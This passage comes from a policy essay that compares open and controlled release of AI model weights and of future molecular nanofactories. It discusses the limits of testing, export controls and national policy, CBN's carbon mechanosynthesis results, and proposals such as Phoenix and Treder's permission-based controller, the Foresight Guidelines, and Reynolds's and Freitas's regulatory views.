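A test can be inconclusive even with the right attacker. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosts that model, but a developer with the same doubts about an open model would have to settle them before release.

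NIST, the US standards agency, issued draft guidance in 2024 and revised it in January 2025. The agency asks developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure the risk, and make sure they can manage it before release. These steps are sensible, but the guidance is voluntary, so developers can ignore it.

### Export controls and national policy

Governments can also forbid a release, but this works only before publication. In 2012 the Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his bird flu paper to an American journal. It granted the licence, and once the journal published the paper, the government could no longer control access to it.

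The same applies to model weights. In January 2025 the US government announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted published ones. It abandoned the rule in May 2025. The export controls it used on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 worked only because Anthropic hosted the models.

American policy has mostly favoured open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It advised the government to keep monitoring for new risks and be ready to act. This was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it depended on that monitoring continuing.

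President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025, including its reporting requirements for advanced models. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open models. In 2026 the government intervened most forcefully against hosted models, even though providers can recall them. Reflection released Beam, an open model that can't be recalled, after tests the company ran or arranged itself. The hosted models were more capable, which partly explains the difference, but an irreversible release should get at least as much scrutiny as a reversible release of a similarly capable model.

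China has also encouraged open models. Its 2023 interim rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the rules focus more on matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for dangerous abilities.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards and documentation before release. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had a national law requiring developers to test a model for biological risks before publishing its weights.

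If only one of the two countries introduced such a law, people could still download the other's models. But the two governments have more reason to cooperate on biology than on hacking, because neither could expect to keep a pandemic outside its borders, while each might hope to use a hacking model against the other. They could agree on which training data developers should leave out and which tests a model should pass. Countries with outbreaks would need a say in that agreement and reliable access to the unfiltered models for their laboratories.

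## Should molecular manufacturing be open or controlled?

As of December 2026 nobody has built a nanofactory, so governments could decide what to do about molecular manufacturing before it exists, whereas they are still deciding what to do about AI models that anyone can already download. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about how dangerous a nanofactory would be, and a few have worked out in some detail how people could share its benefits without having access to everything it could do.

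### Nanomaterials and nanofactories

Most of what companies sell as nanotechnology is material made of very small particles or fibres, such as carbon nanotubes. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) gives the usual size limit as 100 nanometres, or 100 billionths of a metre. These particles can be toxic, and people can inhale them or absorb them through the skin, but they can't build anything. Jacobstein expects regulators to extend existing rules on workplace safety, medicine and pollution to cover them.

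Molecular manufacturing would use machines to position reactive molecules so precisely that they bond where a designer wants. Small parts would join to make bigger ones, up to something the size of a car. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) describes a nanofactory about the size of a microwave oven that would do all this inside its case.

K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to develop molecular manufacturing, estimated that a tabletop factory could copy itself in an hour and that fewer than one operation in a quadrillion would fail. If he is right, a village with one factory in the morning could have a thousand by the evening, given enough power and raw material, and could use them to make water filters or tools. An army could make weapons just as quickly. Some scientists, including the chemist Richard Smalley, have doubted that such machines are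 possible.

### Eighteen carbon atoms

The best evidence that molecular manufacturing might be possible comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company. In May 2026, its researchers reported that they had placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*).

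CBN's researchers inverted a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally maps the atoms on a flat surface by moving a sharp tip over it and measuring a tiny electric current. They scattered tall molecules on a surface and held a flat silicon chip above them, so that each molecule acted as a tip. Each molecule was also a tool, carrying a pair of carbon atoms that it could leave on the chip.

To place a pair, the researchers first knocked two hydrogen atoms off the chip with voltage pulses, which left a spot where carbon could bond. They removed a protective iodine atom from the tool and switched off the voltage. Then they brought the chip and tool together, 50 trillionths of a metre closer on each try, until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the chip away, the pair stayed on it.

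This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. The researchers also added pairs to ones already in place, making chains of four carbon atoms. That matters because a factory has to build upwards as well as across a surface.

Their control is improving. When they used the same tool on bare silicon without preparing a site, it left carbon behind in only 54% of attempts, and they could aim for a particular arrangement for only about five steps in a row. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that they then redesigned the tool to remove silicon atoms instead, replacing one germanium atom with carbon and shortening the molecule's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 trials.

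But small failure rates add up. Putting two four-carbon chains side by side takes four placements, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. If failures are independent, all four would succeed about 70% of the time. At 93% per step, 100 steps in a row would all succeed less than once in a thousand tries. A nanofactory would need billions of steps, which is why Drexler's estimate of one failure in a quadrillion matters so much.

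Speed is another problem. Even at one pair a second, a single tool would need almost 16 years to place a billion atoms, enough for a block smaller than a bacterium. A nanofactory would need vast numbers of tools working at once, each used repeatedly. CBN's researchers moved to a fresh molecule after each pair, and they worked in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero. They reported no moving parts, no machine that made another machine and no way of producing anything in bulk. The experiment shows that chemists can choose where carbon bonds, one of the first abilities a nanofactory would need, but we can learn very little from it about when anyone could build one.

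Drexler favours another route, which starts with proteins. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he recalls proposing in 1981 that designed proteins could serve as the first molecular machinery. Protein design then made disappointing progress for 40 years, until AI made it practical. He still expects a long chain of developments before anyone has a factory, and he thinks AI will determine how quickly they happen. A forecast based on how quickly chemists worked in the past could therefore greatly overestimate the time needed.

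### The case for open designs

In *Open Sourcing Nanotechnology Research and Development*, a 2001 paper on the Foresight Institute's website, the sociologist Bryan Bruns applied the ideas of open-source software to molecular manufacturing. On safety, he assumed that good design could make the technology safe in ordinary use, that nobody could keep it secret for long, and that people would need defences against weapons made with it.

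Engineers have proposed several ways to make ordinary use safe, such as making a self-copying machine depend on an artificial "vitamin", a substance not found in nature, so that an escaped machine could not multiply. Bruns argued that if the design is open, outsiders can check that such features are present and work. Such peer review protects well against accidents. A village clinic that could not check the design of its own factory could rely on independent engineers who had checked it, rather than on the maker's word.

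A good example of his second premise is Drexler himself. Reynolds writes that Drexler's first reaction to the idea of nanotechnology was to keep quiet because of the dangers. He soon realised that if he could think of it, others could too, and later found that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated the basic principles decades earlier.

However, knowing the principle is very different from having a factory. Feynman gave his talk on building with atoms in 1959, and 67 years later the largest pattern in CBN's paper had 18 carbon atoms. Keeping practical know-how secret might gain years, even if it could not work forever. Bruns accepted that openness might spread the information sooner and let more people use it, but concluded that the long-term dangers would be largely the same either way. That may be true, but the years before then could be the most dangerous, and defenders could use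 them to prepare.

For defence, Bruns drew on Drexler's proposal for "active shields", which would find and stop hostile nanomachines much as an immune system deals with germs. He thought open work on shields would bring in more ideas, as it has in work on cryptography and computer viruses. But he admitted that it was far too early to know whether the comparison would hold, and suggested a mixture of open and closed shields. The mixture is sensible because an attacker who had studied the open shields would still face others he had never seen.

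### Can a licence make people keep safety features?

An open-source licence can require anyone who builds on a design to meet certain conditions. Bruns proposed licences that require safety features, so that the best and most accessible tools would all have them. He also warned about giving designs away without conditions. RasMol, a popular program for viewing molecules, was in the public domain, and companies built closed commercial products from its code.

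A licence mainly restrains people who fear a lawsuit, so it would do little to stop a terrorist. Bruns's idea is more useful against carelessness and idle mischief. If every good design comes with safety features that are difficult to remove, a small business in a hurry or a bored teenager will probably leave them in. But AI could make them easier to remove.

### Two conditions about AI

Bruns twice made his argument depend on the absence of advanced AI. He expected molecular manufacturing to take decades or longer to develop, "at least if advanced artificial intelligence is not available". He repeated the condition when he argued that safety features could stop people without advanced technical skills from misusing the technology.

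Neither condition looks safe in 2026. AI models find software flaws that experts missed for decades, and Drexler credits AI with reopening his route to molecular machinery. If development speeds up, defenders will have less time to prepare, although they will also be able to design defences faster.

The loss of the second condition is more worrying. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, recounts a journalist's visit to an Austrian programmer who had put a virus-making program on his website. The journalist chose the virus's name and what damage it should do, and the program wrote it. Skilled programmers wrote such tools, and "script kiddies", usually teenagers or students who couldn't write a virus themselves, released the results. An AI model could do the same for nanotechnology if it could redesign a machine to work without its artificial vitamin. Bruns had thought such a redesign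 would take substantial extra expertise and effort.

In the biology trials of 2025, AI helped novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. A nanofactory that could build anything would do the laboratory work itself. Someone with an unrestricted nanofactory would need only a design, and design is the kind of work AI helps with most.

Part of the case for openness still holds, because outsiders can review products and safety features, and AI may make them better at it. But publishing the complete design of a machine that can build another machine looks much riskier than it did in 2001. Bruns suggested a compromise in which open programs would direct a factory with a closed core, which would check each program before running it. He also suggested making small standard blocks in secure plants and letting anyone design with them.

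### A factory that asks permission

Phoenix and Treder developed a similar compromise in much more detail. They begin by distinguishing the factory from its products. A nanofactory could make weapons or uncontrolled self-copying machines, but a car made in one couldn't copy itself any more than a steel car can. Regulators could therefore treat most of the products like ordinary goods and keep the strictest controls for the factory.

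Suppose a clinic wants to make a surgical clamp. Its factory requests permission from a central controller, which finds the clamp in its library of approved designs and checks the conditions attached to it. A medical tool might require a request from a doctor, a commercial design might require payment, and some countries might forbid certain products. If the request meets the conditions, the controller sends the design with a cryptographic signature, a code that nobody else can produce. The factory checks the signature before building the clamp and rejects any design without one.

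The clinic could also ask for a second factory. The controller could allow unlimited copying, because each new factory would have the same restrictions as the first.

The factory would continuously report its condition to the controller, who would learn of any attempt to take it apart as it happened and could send the police. In the strictest version, a factory that lost its connection would permanently disable itself, so a thief could not carry it off and study it without being detected. If engineers discovered a security flaw in one model, the controller could remotely switch off every factory of that model.

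Inventors would work with blocks about 1,000 atoms on each side, or a billion atoms in all. A block could hold a tiny motor or a computer, but no block would contain tools for bonding molecules, and the blocks themselves would be too big to do that job. An inventor could therefore build a robot out of these blocks but not a new kind of nanofactory, just as a child can build a crane out of Lego but not a machine that moulds Lego bricks.

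Software could approve many designs automatically after checking, for example, how much energy and computing power they contain. More powerful products would require an engineering certificate, and regulators would look closely at the few that needed a new ability.

Phoenix and Treder's plan has an important advantage over the access programmes for AI models, which can turn away a poor clinic because they grant access based on who the user is. Under the plan, approval depends mostly on what the user wants to make, so the clinic gets its clamp on the same terms as a rich hospital, unless the design costs money.

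### One broken factory

The plan fails badly if somebody breaks the restrictions on even one factory, because that factory could build others without restrictions. If each factory can copy itself in an hour, one unrestricted factory could become more than a thousand in ten hours and more than a million in twenty. If copying takes a week, reaching a million would take twenty weeks. Phoenix and Treder recognise this danger and say that the factory must be extremely hard to tamper with.

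They thought engineers could make the controls "virtually unbreakable" with methods already used in smart cards and mobile phones. That was too optimistic, since AI models have now found thousands of flaws in widely used software, many of them decades old. Even if no flaw affected every factory, thieves with a million factories to choose from would need to break into only one.

Remote shutdown helps only until a thief removes a factory's restrictions, since he will also remove the connection used to shut it down. The artificial vitamins would be a useful second barrier. If every factory, even one without restrictions, needed an ingredient that only a few guarded plants supplied, the thief could build copies only until he ran out of it.

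The choice of ingredient matters, though, because a factory that can make almost any substance might be able to make its own vitamin. A rare chemical element would be a better choice, since rearranging atoms doesn't turn one element into another. The thief would then have to steal more of the element or redesign the factory to do without it.

### One controller for everyone

Phoenix and Treder's controller would have more power over daily life than any AI company has now. If it refused a design, nobody could make that product in a legal factory. A government that ran the library could remove the design for a device that helps dissidents communicate in secret. Its records of what everyone had made could also endanger people in hiding, as Bostrom's freedom tags could.

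Even an honest controller could leave people without help in an emergency. Phoenix and Treder list emergency aid among the benefits of nanofactories. But under the strictest version of their plan, if a flood cut the network, every factory in the area would permanently disable itself just when people needed clean water. An enemy could do the same to a whole country by cutting its connections. Factories could instead pause during an outage and restart afterwards, but then a thief could disconnect one without permanently disabling it.

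Spreading the power among several controllers only partly solves the problem. The most careless controller sets the standard for the whole world if any one of them can approve a design, and the strictest does if all of them must agree. A better arrangement would let each of several independent bodies approve ordinary products, but require all of them to agree before anyone could make weapons or anything that places molecules. If one body refused someone a water filter, that person could then go to another.

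Money is likely to cause disputes too. Phoenix and Treder want the library to enforce patents and other licensing terms, and they say more rules will be needed to protect existing commercial and military interests. A factory might make a medicine for almost nothing while the patent owner charged more than poor patients could pay. This would be no worse than today, but it would fall short of the end to poverty that the technology's supporters expect.

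### Why strict rules could make things worse

Phoenix and Treder warn that too much restriction would create a black market. They argue that once one nanofactory exists, a second team could develop another far more easily, and that the second project would be far more dangerous than the first. They therefore want the first factory to be widely available, so that fewer people have a reason to build or buy an illegal one.

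In Phoenix and Treder's account, the rate at which people find another route to a technology depends on how generous the policy is. Commey's model of substitutes misses this because he assumes a fixed rate, whatever the policy. Most people will be content with legal factories that make cheap medicines and tools for everyone. But if the factories make only a few expensive products, honest engineers may help to develop an illegal alternative, which weapon makers could also use.

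Generous access to useful products would not satisfy someone who wants a weapon. It would leave him with fewer skilled helpers and a smaller market to hide in, which might delay him by years, but the library would still have to block his requests. Restrictions should probably be quite light for useful products and very strict for weapons and new factories.

This is harder than it sounds because many dangerous products contain nothing unusual. Jacobstein lists "large quantities of inexpensive and super strong conventional weapon systems" among the risks. An army could build these from billion-atom blocks without placing any molecules itself. The block limit protects people from uncontrolled copying, but protection from a million drones depends entirely on the approval system, and a government may well approve its own drones.

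### Heaven or apocalypse

Jamais Cascio was less certain about openness here than in his 2004 essay. For the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which had published Phoenix and Treder's plan, he sketched four possible futures. They differ in whether a few central authorities or many people make the rules, and in whether people use the technology boldly or hold back until they understand it. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology* quotes his account of the two futures in which many people share control.

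Cascio called the bold one "Open Source Heaven/Open Source Apocalypse". In the good version, widespread knowledge makes the world safer because more people can recognise and respond to accidents and threats. In the bad version, angry individuals use the same knowledge to cause destruction without warning, from anywhere. He leaned towards the good version, but accepted that humanity would not last long if everyone knew how to build a device that could destroy the planet at the push of a button.

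The double name is accurate. Both versions have the same rules and the same openness, so which one people get depends not on the policy alone but on whether many careful people can stop one angry person in time. Cascio argues that leaks reach committed attackers more easily than potential defenders. This is a serious objection to badly kept secrets, but it supports better security as much as openness.

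In the cautious version, people have wide access to the technology and use it first to deal with extreme poverty, hunger and global warming, which gives them time to think about the future they want. Anyone who tries to seize power faces a public that has the same tools. Cascio considered this the least likely of the four versions. It depends on billions of people voluntarily holding back, and a few who refused could ruin it for everyone else.

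The Center later ran a larger exercise. According to ScienceBlog's *Scenario series depicts nanotech revolution*, more than 50 people from six continents worked on it in 2007 and produced eight scenarios. Cascio, by then the Center's director of impacts analysis, said the scenarios were not predictions.

### Freitas's alternative to a ban

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who co-wrote the 2026 carbon paper, argues that trying to stop the research would make the world more dangerous. He says a ban would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups that might otherwise develop defences. He approvingly quotes Joy himself, who said in 2003 that people should do whatever they can to give "the good guys a head start".

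Freitas also quotes a historical argument by Glenn Reynolds. In 1875 Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets, and in the Second World War German missiles fell on London rather than British missiles on Germany. The example is weaker than it looks, because nearly 70 years passed between the law and the missiles, and the law did not stop the government from doing its own research. Having a weapon also does not always provide a defence against it. British rockets of the same kind could have struck back at Germany, but they could not have shot down a V-2 on its way to London.

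Freitas wants governments to ban only the most dangerous machines, those that could survive outdoors and make copies of themselves from living things or other natural materials. People often call the result of such copying "grey goo". He quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's explanation of why this could not happen by accident. Such a machine would have to move around, protect itself with a shell, carry its own blueprints, turn random chemicals into raw material and build with it. The parts of a nanofactory can only build, and they stop working when removed, so somebody would have to combine all five abilities on purpose.

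Freitas would regulate everything else according to its risk. Anybody can buy a highway flare, for example, but in most American states only licensed professionals can buy large fireworks, and only a few governments have nuclear weapons. Because some people will break the rules, he wants better monitoring and defences set up in advance. He compares them to firefighting, which ranges from kitchen extinguishers to fleets of aircraft for forest fires.

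This is the most practical of the proposals, but it relies heavily on the defences. Firefighters can usually contain a fire because it spreads over the ground from a place they can find. Freitas expects defences against mechanical replicators to be at least as good as those against harmful germs, which is not very reassuring after COVID-19, when people in poor countries waited longest for vaccines. If a mechanical replicator spread as fast as a virus, those countries would need the defences in place before it appeared.

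### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Institute tried to turn ideas like these into rules at a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, with Drexler, Reynolds and others. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces the resulting principles.

The guidelines treat products and production differently, as Phoenix and Treder later did. Under the guidelines, everyone should have access to the products, except those that endanger global security. But developers should share the ability to build molecular manufacturing systems only with "responsible actors" who have agreed to follow the guidelines.

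One rule, which Kurzweil endorsed, forbids machines that can copy themselves in nature. Others concern the design of self-copying machines:

- They should keep their instructions encrypted, so that a copying error makes the instructions useless instead of producing a mutant.
- They should leave a record of the copies they make.
- Designers can add further limits, such as a dependence on an artificial fuel or a date after which the machine stops working.

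The guidelines also suggest cheaper insurance for companies that comply. In a discussion of the guidelines in May 2000, Joy similarly suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. The idea is clever because an insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the laboratory. It would work less well for a disaster too large for any insurer to cover.

The rules are voluntary. In the 2006 version, laboratories, companies and governments score themselves from 0 to 5, so a reckless company could give itself a 5. Jacobstein admits that people do not agree on who counts as a responsible actor. This matters a great deal to poorer countries, because rich ones might not count them as responsible.

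He defends a light touch by arguing that people will ignore rules that are too strict or move their research underground. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be a bit too cautious, but said people could always relax them later.

The guidelines have had little effect on American law. In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-copying machines and defences against them. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for making materials and devices.

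### Reynolds's legal analysis

In 2003, Reynolds compared three policies: a ban, which he thought unworkable; military control; and light regulation of civilian research. Military control has some appeal for a government because molecular manufacturing could matter as much in this century as steamships and modern guns did in the nineteenth. American law already treats some knowledge about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone discovers it.

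Reynolds shows how absurd secrecy rules can become. In 1953 a scientist who had left the atomic weapons programme did some calculations of his own. He thought they would count as secret, so he asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a safe to keep them in. The request caused turmoil because he had no security clearance, so the law forbade him to have his own work. Reynolds expects worse trouble with nanotechnology because far more people have the relevant knowledge and experiments are easier to start.

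Reynolds also worries about what the military would do with its monopoly. If the technology could cure cancer or old age, officials would either keep the cures from everyone else or decide who got them, and politicians might reward their supporters with secret treatments. The sick would then depend entirely on people with no duty to explain their choices. Citing Bruns on open-source software, Reynolds adds that civilian technology tends to be more reliable because more people use it and find its faults.

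The third policy, which Reynolds prefers, is modeled on the early regulation of genetic engineering. In 1974 scientists called for a halt to certain experiments until they understood the risks. They met the following year at Asilomar in California to work out guidelines. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made the guidelines official for the research it funded, and many private companies followed them voluntarily. The industry grew, and the epidemics critics had feared did not occur.

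This history is encouraging, but it proves less than Reynolds suggests. He says himself that the early fears turned out to be overblown, so the guidelines never had to stop a determined person from doing something truly dangerous. The National Institutes of Health also funded much of the research and could make that funding conditional on good behaviour, an influence nobody would have over millions of people with factories at home.

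American law would also limit what the government could do. Reynolds thinks the government can regulate research for safety, for example by requiring laboratories to contain self-copying machines, but that a rule meant to stop people from learning something would probably conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. A court might therefore uphold a ban on running an unrestricted factory but strike down a ban on publishing its design. The government would then control the machines but not the knowledge, which is fairly close to what Phoenix and Treder want.

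Reynolds also warns that strict rules can defeat their own purpose. American safety officials once had such strict requirements for regulating workplace poisons that they managed to control only ten of the many in use. Tough rules for new products can also keep older, more dangerous ones in use. If a nano-built water filter took ten years to approve, people would keep drinking dirty water in the meantime, and few of them would be counted as victims of regulation.

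He would rather regulate gradually and learn from experience. That seems right for research at its present stage, because nobody can do harm with 18 carbon atoms, and open publication lets other scientists check CBN's results and start thinking about defences. But learning from experience becomes dangerous once a factory can copy itself. The first mistake might be impossible to undo, so the controls would have to be ready before the first such factory is.

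### How a nanofactory differs from an AI model

A nanofactory's design would be a file, like the weights of an AI model, and anyone who had it could share it. The file would be useless to anyone who couldn't build the first factory, which today would take a laboratory far more advanced than CBN's. But once unrestricted factories existed, anyone who owned one could build anything in the file. The time to decide whether to publish is therefore before the first factory works, when publication still seems harmless.

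Controlling raw materials would not help much. Inspectors can watch for uranium because it is rare, but Jacobstein points out that mature nanofactories could use carbon, which is everywhere. The table compares both kinds of nanofactory with both kinds of AI model. Its nanofactory entries describe proposals and could turn out to be wrong.

| | Open nanofactory design | Restricted nanofactory | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
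|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Anyone can copy the design, and each factory can build another | Factories can build more with the same limits; a broken one can build more without them | Anyone can copy the file | Users get no copy, though thieves may steal one and rivals may imitate it |
| Recall | Nobody can recall the design, and police would have to find each factory | The controller can switch off connected factories but not broken ones | Nobody can recall it | The provider can withdraw it at once |
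| Monitoring | Nobody, unless owners leave a reporting feature in place | The controller sees every request | Nobody | The provider sees every request |
| Physical inputs | A first factory, power and mostly carbon, and perhaps an artificial "vitamin" | The same, plus a constant network connection | Powerful chips and electricity | An internet connection for the user and a data centre for the provider |
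| Speed of defence | Owners could make a new defence quickly, but only after someone had designed it | The controller could block a dangerous design and send out a defensive one the same day, but people would still have to put the defence in place | Software repairs spread in minutes, though many organisations install them late; vaccines take months | The provider can block a method of attack for all its users, but victims still need repairs or vaccines |
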